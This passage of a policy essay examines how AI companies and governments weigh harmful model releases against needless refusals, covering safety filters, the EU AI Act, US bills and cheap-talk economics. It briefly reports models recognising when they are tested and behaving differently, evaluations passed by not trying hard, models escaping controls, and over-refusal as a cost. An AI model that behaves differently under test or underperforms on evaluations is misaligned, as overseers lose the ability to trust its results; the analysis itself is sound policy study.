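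A company could believe that one risk is "just as real" as the other and still consider a harmful answer 1,000 times worse than a needless refusal. The constitution comes closer to a weighting where it advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to do harm. This implies a weighting of at least 999 to 1 in the first case and nearly a million to 1 in the second. Other tasks are fine even if most people who ask have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks belong at which level, so these examples show how far the weighting can vary, but nobody could check them as actual settings.

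The wording of the January 2026 constitution also leaves slightly more room for refusals than an earlier text, which Weiss (2025) posted as *Claude 4.5 Opus Soul Document*. Failing to be as helpful as possible was "always a cost" in the earlier text and is costly "in most cases" in the constitution.

OpenAI argued against broad refusals in March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o and relaxed some of its rules. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained the change in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach focused on real-world harm. In extracts that lennxa posted under the same title, Jang adds that broad restrictions always feel safest and easiest, and that "we rarely consider the negative impacts of inaction". She mentions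 the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of drug regulators use for patients who die waiting for a medicine, but finds it too morbid for her purpose.

In the post, Jang leans towards fewer refusals and admits that people at AI companies tend to overlook one of the errors, but does not say how many harmful images OpenAI would tolerate in return for more freedom. The Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour, does not say either. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, a revision in early 2025 had already endorsed intellectual freedom while keeping restrictions on concrete harm.

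By late 2026, the companies had kept the principle but set much stricter limits on a few subjects. OpenAI accepted more mistaken refusals in biology even as it reduced them elsewhere. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and said that its filters would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". These filters blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. As with Anthropic's delay in November, a stronger model could explain the wider margin without any change in the company's values.

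### Why a release decision is harder

A company can correct a safeguard quickly once someone measures its errors. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. With the outer filters off, the model refused only 2.1 percent of requests in one high-risk biology test, although earlier models had refused all of them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, well before the public launch on 17 November. The full system, with its filters on, had refused the requests throughout.

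Filters can also change after a launch. SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly, and in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. The company that runs a filter can retune it without changing the model, as seconds0 points out in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Error rates from a system card can therefore be out of date within months, but the company can also undo a bad setting.

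A developer can check a filter by asking specialists how many of 10,000 blocked requests were harmless. It can't estimate the risk of a release this way, because it releases a given model only once and may be unable to reverse that release. Many of the dangers are also ones that no filter can prevent, such as theft of the model or rivals speeding up in response.

The weighting a company reveals through its filters is not much help in predicting its releases either. In the earlier example, the stricter filter lets through nearly 997,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. If the only alternative were no model, withholding it would make sense only if a harmful answer were about 100,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. Companies with weightings of 200 to 1 and 50,000 to 1 would therefore both release the model, even though the second gives harmful answers 250 times as much weight.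 The calculation also assumes that harmful answers do roughly similar damage, which is false if one could help start a pandemic.

Part of a release can still work like a filter. When a company opens a model to a few hundred vetted organisations, watches what they do and then admits more, it makes a series of smaller, reversible decisions. OpenAI is widening access to Daybreak in this way. It could publish how many legitimate applicants it turned away and how many approved users abused their access. Outsiders could then use its cutoff for approval to estimate how heavily it weighs one error against the other.

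## What weighting do governments state for AI?

No major AI law, order or summit statement gives a figure for how much worse it is to permit a harmful system than to restrict a useful one. Many mention both errors, and a few rank the interests at stake. More often, governments set a weighting indirectly by deciding who must prove what before a company can sell a system or an official can stop it.

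### Europe's precautionary principle

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the EU handles uncertain dangers. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted officials to invoke precaution when scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials must then compare the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, in both the short and the long term. Sunstein does not object to this version of the principle because it requires officials to consider both the error of acting needlessly and the error of failing to act.

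The Commission also came close to stating a weighting. Following the European courts, it wrote that public health should "undoubtedly be given greater weight" than economic considerations. That wording is consistent with a weight of 1.1 or 1,000. The ranking also helps only when health conflicts with money. It does not help a regulator decide whether to allow an AI system that looks for tumours, because both choices put health at risk. Without the system, some patients may die because nobody found their cancer in time. With it, others may die because it missed a tumour that a doctor would have seen.

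The Communication separates the caution that scientists build into their estimates from the caution that officials apply when they decide. According to an annex, a series of worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, though it makes an underestimate unlikely. If a risk is the product of three quantities and scientists double each one to be safe, their estimate is eight times too high. An official who then compares it with a strict cut-off adds caution a second time. Anthropic's August risk rating, which reflected both new evidence and a wish not to underestimate the risk, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

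The Commission regards deciding how much risk to accept as "eminently political". Majone (2002) objected that the approach is "deeply ambiguous" and tends to widen regulators' discretion, which they can use to protect domestic industry as well as public health. The Commission had acknowledged the danger of disguised protectionism, and it required precautionary measures to be consistent with earlier measures against similar risks. Outsiders can check this consistency without knowing the weighting.

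### How does a burden of proof set a weighting?

The EU has two rules for who must prove whether a product is safe, and each implies a weighting without stating it. A drug, pesticide or food additive counts as dangerous until its manufacturer supplies evidence that it is safe. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*.

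Criminal law provides the best-known example. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The weighting can also be calculated from the cut-off. If a rule lets companies release a model whenever the probability of danger is below a cut-off *c*, the rule implies that a wrong release is (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad as a wrong refusal.

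| Rule | Release goes ahead if the probability of danger is | Implied weighting (*H*/*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show with 95% certainty that the model is safe | Below 5% | 19 |
| The developer must show that the model is more likely safe than dangerous | Below 50% | 1 |
| The government must show that the model is more likely dangerous than safe | Below 50% | 1 |
| The government must show with 95% certainty that the model is dangerous | Below 95% | 1/19 |

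If a legislature replaced the top rule with the bottom one, it would divide the relative weight given to a wrong release by 361, and no one would have to argue that harm matters less.

The two middle rules give the same result as long as both sides have evidence. When neither does, whoever has the burden of proof loses. For example, an untested drug is kept off the market, while an untested chatbot is not. There is little evidence about a new kind of AI model when a company finishes it, so who has the burden of proof can matter more than the standard of proof, and it also determines who pays for the tests.

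The table simplifies the law, because statutes usually require proof of a risk rather than proof that harm will happen. For example, a judge could be completely certain that a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Working out the weighting therefore requires knowing both how large the risk must be and how sure the judge must be that it is that large, and legislators rarely express either as a number.

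### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few AI practices outright. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must show before selling them that they meet the Act's requirements, though in many cases the provider does the assessment itself. Most other systems need no such proof. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not define that word.

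The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, unless its developer can convince the Commission otherwise. A developer that fails to do so faces extra duties rather than a ban, which limits the damage if the presumption is wrong.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act, requires a developer that signs it to define in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and go ahead only if the model stays within the level it set. The code mentions the precautionary principle, but each developer chooses its own level. It must justify its decision to the Commission's AI Office, but usually not to the public. The rule covers only decisions to go ahead, so a developer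 does not have to justify withholding a harmless model.

In 2026, the EU gave more weight to the costs of regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation followed a European Commission proposal that was part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens" on people, businesses and administrations.

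In the preamble, the lawmakers wrote that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that enforcing the duties on time risked raising costs to a level that did "not justify" keeping the original date. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the postponement aimed to prevent legal uncertainty. None of these reasons implies that AI systems had become safer or that harm from them mattered less. The assessed balance changed because enforcing the duties on time had become more expensive, partly because public bodies were themselves behind schedule.

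The lawmakers described the disadvantages of keeping the date but did not estimate those of moving it. They stated that the amendments would not reduce the protection that the Act is meant to achieve. That may be true of the rules that eventually apply, but they won't protect someone whom a biased hiring system rejects in early 2027. The gap can also last longer than 16 months, because a company that puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change.

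The same regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The preamble discusses both errors in more detail here, explaining why the harm is severe, why providers can still develop general image generators, and why the ban interferes with free expression and business no more than necessary. The ban covers only tools intended to make such material and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could relax one part of the Act and still be strict about a harm that was already widespread and a product that few people would miss.

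### Washington changes direction, twice

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 began with AI's potential for both "promise and peril". It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also discouraged federal agencies from imposing general bans on their own use of generative AI, so it recognised that caution can be excessive, at least in that case.

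Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, he replaced it with an order that described existing policies as barriers to innovation and set the goal of "global AI dominance". The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so new evidence cannot explain the timing. The new officials must have given more weight to lost innovation than their predecessors did, or considered serious harm less likely, or both, but they did not say which.

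The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But it also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

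By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities, and Trump's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to give the government previews voluntarily. The White House withdrew a draft order at the last minute.

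Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed around the start of June, follows the voluntary approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes it in detail. Government agencies set a secret threshold for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. According to this account, the agency could designate a harmless model, which delays the developer and wastes public money, or miss a dangerous one, which the developer may then release without the safeguards it needs.

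The threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of these mistakes the agency is trying harder to avoid. But the voluntary design suggests a lean towards release. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that both the order and officials' statements gave Anthropic good reason to think it could release Claude Fable 5 without explicit approval.

### Two proposals for stopping a model

The American text closest to a stated weighting is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a broad AI law a few days after Trump's order. They introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September, the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

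Under the bill, the largest developers must hire licensed evaluators to check whether the developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. This is an expected-value test that gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of benefit. A model with benefits of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm would be $10 billion. If the chance were 3 percent, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

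This comparison seems to count every anticipated benefit, but the only harms it counts are catastrophic risks, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in unrelated frauds, the $2 billion loss would not count. The definition therefore makes the test more favourable to release than giving equal weight to benefits and harms would.

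The bill also leans toward narrower coverage. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. They must consider that developers are learning to do more with less computing power, which would normally be a reason to lower it.

Anthropic (2026) proposed an alternative in June, a policy framework with several ways to block unsafe models. Governments could combine these to balance the risks of "inadequately safeguarded models" and "overbroad regulation" in different ways. The company then circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

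The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act, and on Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
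| On what grounds? | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What happens before a hearing? | The Secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding | The department must first make its case in court |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The Secretary, at a hearing after the order | The department, before any order |

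Both proposals involve harms of similar size and require the government to prove its case. But under the FRONTIER Act, a harmless model may be unavailable for weeks before a judge sees the evidence, whereas under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model may stay in use while the parties argue.

The draft also tells the court to decide every question without deference to the department, and to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. American judges considering an injunction normally weigh the hardship on both sides, but this wording draws their attention to only one. A defender could reply that the court would already have found an imminent risk of mass casualties.

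A high burden of proof can come from distrust of whoever would use the power, so it doesn't show that Anthropic minds catastrophe less than the bill's sponsors do. If officials might block a model to punish a company they dislike, their saying it is dangerous is weaker evidence that it is. Hashim thinks the draft was written by a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted, and he accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first. Both motives lead to the same clause, and a stated weighting would have helped readers tell them apart.

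The draft is stricter in other respects. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. However, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas the June framework had suggested that governments explore licensing. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

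### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but warned that the bill might curtail innovation. He also objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous.

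Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a size threshold and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His objection to the first bill's scope therefore cannot fully explain why he accepted the second. The bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but gives the state no new power to stop a release.

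A disclosure law reduces the harm from misjudging the danger in either direction. If the danger is imaginary, companies have done some unnecessary paperwork, and if it is real, officials at least get a warning. California could therefore pass SB 53 without deciding how much innovation to give up for safety. A developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined, so the state in effect enforces whatever weighting each company built into its framework, and a company with a lax framework has less to comply with. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

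### Britain and the four summits

Britain has mostly treated early legislation as the greater danger. Its 2023 white paper set out a "pro-innovation" approach that relied on existing regulators, and that October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the country would not rush to regulate. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

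Sunak also started a series of international meetings whose emphasis has changed each time.

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** At the AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also wanted people everywhere to share in the benefits.
- **Seoul, May 2024.** Governments gave innovation and inclusion equal billing with safety. Sixteen companies promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds.
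- **Paris, February 2025.** The AI Action Summit concentrated on investment, access and sustainability. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** India organised the AI Impact Summit around "People, Planet and Progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as economic growth and access to computing power.

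The change of emphasis is clear, but it is weak evidence that governments had come to consider AI safer. The host sets the agenda, and India had reasons to care about access regardless of its views on catastrophic risk. Joint statements also conceal disagreement. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the one in Paris, but their positions differed. The American delegation was hostile to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not do enough on national security.

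### The evidence dilemma

The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition, published in February, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove needless or ineffective and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

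The experts were not supposed to recommend policies, and they did not state which mistake is worse. Their description can support either side. For example, Newsom accepted in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he also wanted rules to follow the evidence.

The report gives a reason to doubt that waiting will always bring better evidence: models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in use. A regulator might then learn little from more months of the same tests. But some early measures produce evidence themselves. If developers have to report incidents, a government learns how often models escape their controls, and it can easily repeal the duty later. The dilemma is therefore much harder for a ban than for a reporting rule.

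### What does the FDA publish?

The FDA has gone further than any AI regulator in publishing how it reasons about both sides of a decision. Under the framework that Congress ordered in 2012, its reviewers fill in a table with four rows:

- how serious the disease is
- what other treatments exist
- what benefits the drug has
- what risks it has, and how doctors could manage them.

For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then write a summary explaining whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In the first two rows, they have to consider what patients would lose without the drug. AI safety frameworks mostly leave out this kind of loss.

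The FDA's framework does not include a weighting. When planning it, the agency chose a mainly qualitative approach because it feared that numerical weights could hide expert judgement behind a formula. Congress specified that the framework would not change the legal standard for approval. Researchers had to calculate for themselves which error rates in drug trials would do the least harm.

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 shows how much this leaves to judgement. Of the 11 outside advisers who voted on the main evidence that the drug worked, ten rejected it and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewers were also unconvinced. The agency approved the drug anyway because it removed a protein from the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. Readers of the published reviews could follow the argument in detail, but they could not tell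 how much the officials who approved the drug were more optimistic about the evidence and how much they were more willing to take a chance for patients with few alternatives.

For a long time, the FDA also explained its approvals much more openly than its refusals. When it turned down a drug, it sent the company a confidential letter, and the company decided what to tell the public. Outsiders who suspected the FDA of excess caution could therefore rarely read its reasons for refusing a drug. In July 2025, the agency published more than 200 of these letters, all for products it had later approved. In September, it released others and promised to publish future letters promptly.

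## Can a stated weighting be gamed?

The FDA feared that a weighting could hide expert judgement. People could also manipulate a published weighting. The company or regulator that publishes it could misstate it, and developers could adjust their models or tests so that they just pass. Rivals could exploit a company's declared caution or use its declared boldness as an excuse. Interest groups could lobby to change the figure, and the publisher could revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

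### Would a developer state its true weighting?

A company can describe itself as cautious without giving anything up. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) made this complaint in June. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, released Claude Fable 5 and filed confidentially to sell shares. The article suggests that such warnings may serve as "reputational insurance" in case something goes wrong.

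Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Listeners can still learn something from cheap talk, as long as it is not too precise. An example adapted from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, shows why.

Suppose a regulator wants careless developers to undergo more outside testing than careful ones, but only the developers know their own weightings. Depending on the weighting, the right amount of testing is 0, 4, 8 or 12 weeks, each equally likely. Every developer would like three weeks less than the right amount. (Even a careless developer wants some testing, because it catches embarrassing mistakes.)

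If the regulator believed exact statements, a developer that should get 12 weeks would claim to need 8, because that is only one week short of the 9 it wants. A developer that should get 8 would claim to need 4 for the same reason. The regulator can work this out, so it cannot simply believe exact statements.

Now suppose a developer can only describe its weighting as "lax" or "not lax". The regulator requires 12 weeks of testing if the developer says "lax", and otherwise 4 weeks, the average of 0, 4 and 8. The laxest developer wants 9 weeks. It tells the truth because lying would cut the requirement by 8 weeks, to 4, which is further from 9 than 12 is. The other three also tell the truth, because they prefer 4 weeks to 12.

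*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that this pattern is general. When the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker reveals only the range in which its private information lies. The closer their interests are, the narrower the ranges can be. If a developer wanted as little testing as possible regardless of its weighting, the regulator would learn nothing from its statement.

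### Why a regulator might speak in ranges

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied the result to central banks. Because the Federal Reserve wants to influence what people expect, it cannot credibly state its goals precisely and can only give ranges. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, illustrates the argument with a bank regulator, whose position resembles that of an AI regulator announcing how much risk it will tolerate.

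Suppose the regulator's preferred level of risk could be anywhere from 0 to 24 (Haubrich uses a scale of 0 to 1), and banks always want to take 1 more than it prefers. If banks believed exact announcements, the regulator would announce 1 less than it wanted. Banks would learn to add 2, the regulator would subtract more, and soon its figures would be meaningless. The regulator can avoid this problem by announcing only which of three ranges its preferred level falls in.

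| Announcement | Risk the regulator prefers | Banks' best guess | Risk banks take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Medium | 12 to 20 | 16 | 17 |
| High | 20 to 24 | 22 | 23 |

A regulator that prefers exactly 12 would get 7 by announcing "low" and 17 by announcing "medium". Both are 5 away from what it wants, so it has no reason to lie. It does better with "low" if it prefers less than 12, and with "medium" if it prefers slightly more. The same holds at 20, where the choice is between 17 and 23. At most three ranges work here. If banks wanted to take 3 more than the regulator preferred, only two ranges would work, and if they wanted 6 more, banks would learn nothing from any announcement.

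The ranges are wider at the cautious end because banks push towards more risk, which gives every regulator a reason to sound stricter than it is. A strict AI regulator could therefore struggle to convince developers of exactly how strict it is.

Haubrich also doubts that the scheme would be stable. A regulator could improvise and announce a range of 10 to 20, hoping that banks would take it literally and settle on 16. If banks responded to every small change in wording with a small change in behaviour, the regulator would again benefit from small lies. A fixed menu, like the three phrases the Fed adopted in 2000, leaves less room for this. Banks also differ in how much risk they want, so a statement may be credible to one but not to another.

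But a mixed audience can also make a speaker more honest. A developer might want regulators to think it is careful and customers to think it rarely refuses a request, but it can't give both impressions with one published figure. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that such conflicting incentives can sometimes make a speaker more believable in public than in private. Outsiders could also compare the stated weighting with the developer's choices about misuse filters, though these are weak evidence of how it weighs a catastrophe.

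### Choosing to be vague

A decision-maker may prefer to be vague because its priorities could change. *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (Cukierman and Meltzer, 1986) describes a central banker whose weighting of economic growth against inflation shifts over time. Only the banker knows the current weighting. The public tries to infer it from the growth of the money supply, but the banker controls that growth imperfectly, so people cannot tell a change of priorities from a mistake.

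The banker could control the money supply more precisely, but sometimes he does better with imprecise control. It lets him surprise people with extra money when he cares most about growth, and leave the unavoidable opposite surprises for times when he cares more about inflation. Although the surprises average zero, he gains from their timing.

A vague safety framework could give a developer the same freedom. The developer could release models boldly when it badly needed revenue and carefully at other times, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its priorities had changed or it had made an honest mistake. In Cukierman and Meltzer's model, ambiguity appeals most to a policymaker who has unpredictable goals and cares a lot about the near future. AI companies in a close race may fit both descriptions.

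Faust and Svensson (2001) found in *Transparency and Credibility* that publishing the weighting can make matters worse. In their model, people cannot see a central bank's goals, so they infer them from results. If the bank lets inflation rise, people conclude that it cares little about inflation and expect more of it, which makes the bank's job harder later. The bank is therefore more careful not to let inflation rise. It is more careful still if people get better information about what it intended, because its reputation then depends more on its actions. But if people can observe its goals directly, its actions no longer affect its reputation, so it loses this reason for restraint, and the result is the worst outcome in the model.

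This result applies only partly to AI. In the model, people can respond to the bank's goals only by changing their expectations. If a developer published an alarming weighting, customers could leave, employees could resign and legislators could intervene. A published weighting is also only a claim about the developer's goals, and people would keep checking that claim against the developer's conduct. Still, the result is a reason for a developer to explain individual decisions and mistakes as well as its general values.

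In August 2026, Anthropic explained why some of its safety filters had not run, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors. The company said that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logs. Its staff found no clear misuse in the transcripts they reviewed, but Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Without the explanation, an outsider who discovered the failure might have concluded that Anthropic cared little about the danger. Readers who believed the explanation could treat the failure as an oversight rather than as evidence of Anthropic's weighting.

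Vagueness can also reflect real uncertainty. Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, model a central bank that has imperfect forecasts and worries about how confident the public thinks it is. The bank is deliberately imprecise, but less so when it is more confident. Internal Fed documents and newspaper reports largely fit this pattern.

### Can developers shape the evidence?

A company can publish an honest weighting and then get around it by changing its estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose it considers a wrong release 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so it releases a model only if the chance of danger is below 1 percent. Its staff think a new model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If they revisit their assumptions until the estimate falls to 0.9 percent, the company can release the model without changing its weighting. Outsiders might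 not notice for years. Even if the true chance were 5 percent for every model, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of the first 20 released was dangerous.

Drug companies face a similar temptation, and researchers can look for signs of it in public data. A trial's p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong, in either direction, if the drug did nothing. A result usually passes if its p-value is below 5 percent. (This matches the 2.5 percent mentioned earlier, because half of these chance results would make the drug look harmful.) If companies nudged disappointing results past the threshold, suspiciously many p-values would fall just below 5 percent.

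Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in the main outcomes of trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. They examined phase II (mid-stage) trials and the larger phase III trials that companies use to seek approval. Overall, they found no pile-up of results that barely passed, but in phase III trials run by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold.

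Significant results were also more common in phase III than in phase II. This need not mean that anyone cheated, because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Suppose half of 100 drugs work, each trial detects 80 percent of the drugs that work, and 2.5 percent of useless drugs pass by luck. About 41 drugs would pass phase II. If only those went on to phase III, about 78 percent would pass, even with honest trials. Adda and colleagues linked trials across phases and found that this selection explains almost all of the increase for large companies but leaves part of it unexplained for small ones.

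The drug evidence is fairly reassuring, but AI developers have more freedom. Drug companies generally have to register a trial and its main outcome in advance, so they cannot easily switch to a better-looking outcome later. Tests of dangerous AI abilities have no such registry. An AI model also passes these tests by doing badly, unlike a drug in a trial, so a developer can get the result it wants by not trying hard. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a developer that tries once has a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while one that tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

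### Fitting products to a threshold

The AI industry has already designed products to fall below a legal limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached the limits for both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance as its A100 but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600, which was the limit. This was legal, and the government tightened the rules a year later to cover the new chip.

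Developers have also chosen which test results to show. In April 2025, Meta entered a popular chatbot ranking with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before the launch. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer that wanted a low score to stay under a safety threshold could likewise test many versions and publish the most convenient result.

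It is harder to tell whether developers size their training runs to stay under legal thresholds, because the leading companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. The FRONTIER Act would apply above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ to avoid it and lose almost nothing.

A company that writes its own thresholds can change them instead. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models may give significant help to relevant groups seeking biological weapons but do not meet its threshold. The models might have met the threshold as it was worded until May. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is plausible, but readers can't check whether the test results influenced the new wording.

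### When is a vague rule harder to evade?

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, they decide before anyone drives. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit behaviour that is common and similar from case to case. Major AI releases are rare and differ a lot from one another, which favours standards.

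Standards can also deter people from stopping just short of a limit, but only if the penalty is large. Suppose a developer could use up to 115 units of training compute, where each unit is 10²⁴ operations and is worth $1 million to the developer. A rule fines the developer $20 million for using more than 100 units. The developer stops at 100, because the other 15 units are worth only $15 million, which is less than the fine.

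Suppose a standard replaces the rule, and the chance of a fine rises steadily from zero at 80 units to certainty at 120. If the fine is still $20 million, the developer goes to 115, because the 35 units above 80 are worth $35 million and the expected fine is $17.5 million. If the fine is $100 million, the developer stops at 80. So vagueness makes the developer more careful when the fine is large and less careful when it is small.

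The vague wording in companies' own frameworks lacks even this deterrent, because each company usually decides what its wording means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study that graded twelve frameworks, found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The US government's threshold for hacking ability is harder to evade because it is secret. A developer can't aim just below it, although it might roughly locate the threshold by submitting enough models.

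### What would rivals do with the information?

If a company publishes a cautious weighting, its rivals can expect it to hold back a worrying model. They might test their own models for longer, since they are less worried about losing customers to that company, or they might hurry to win its customers.

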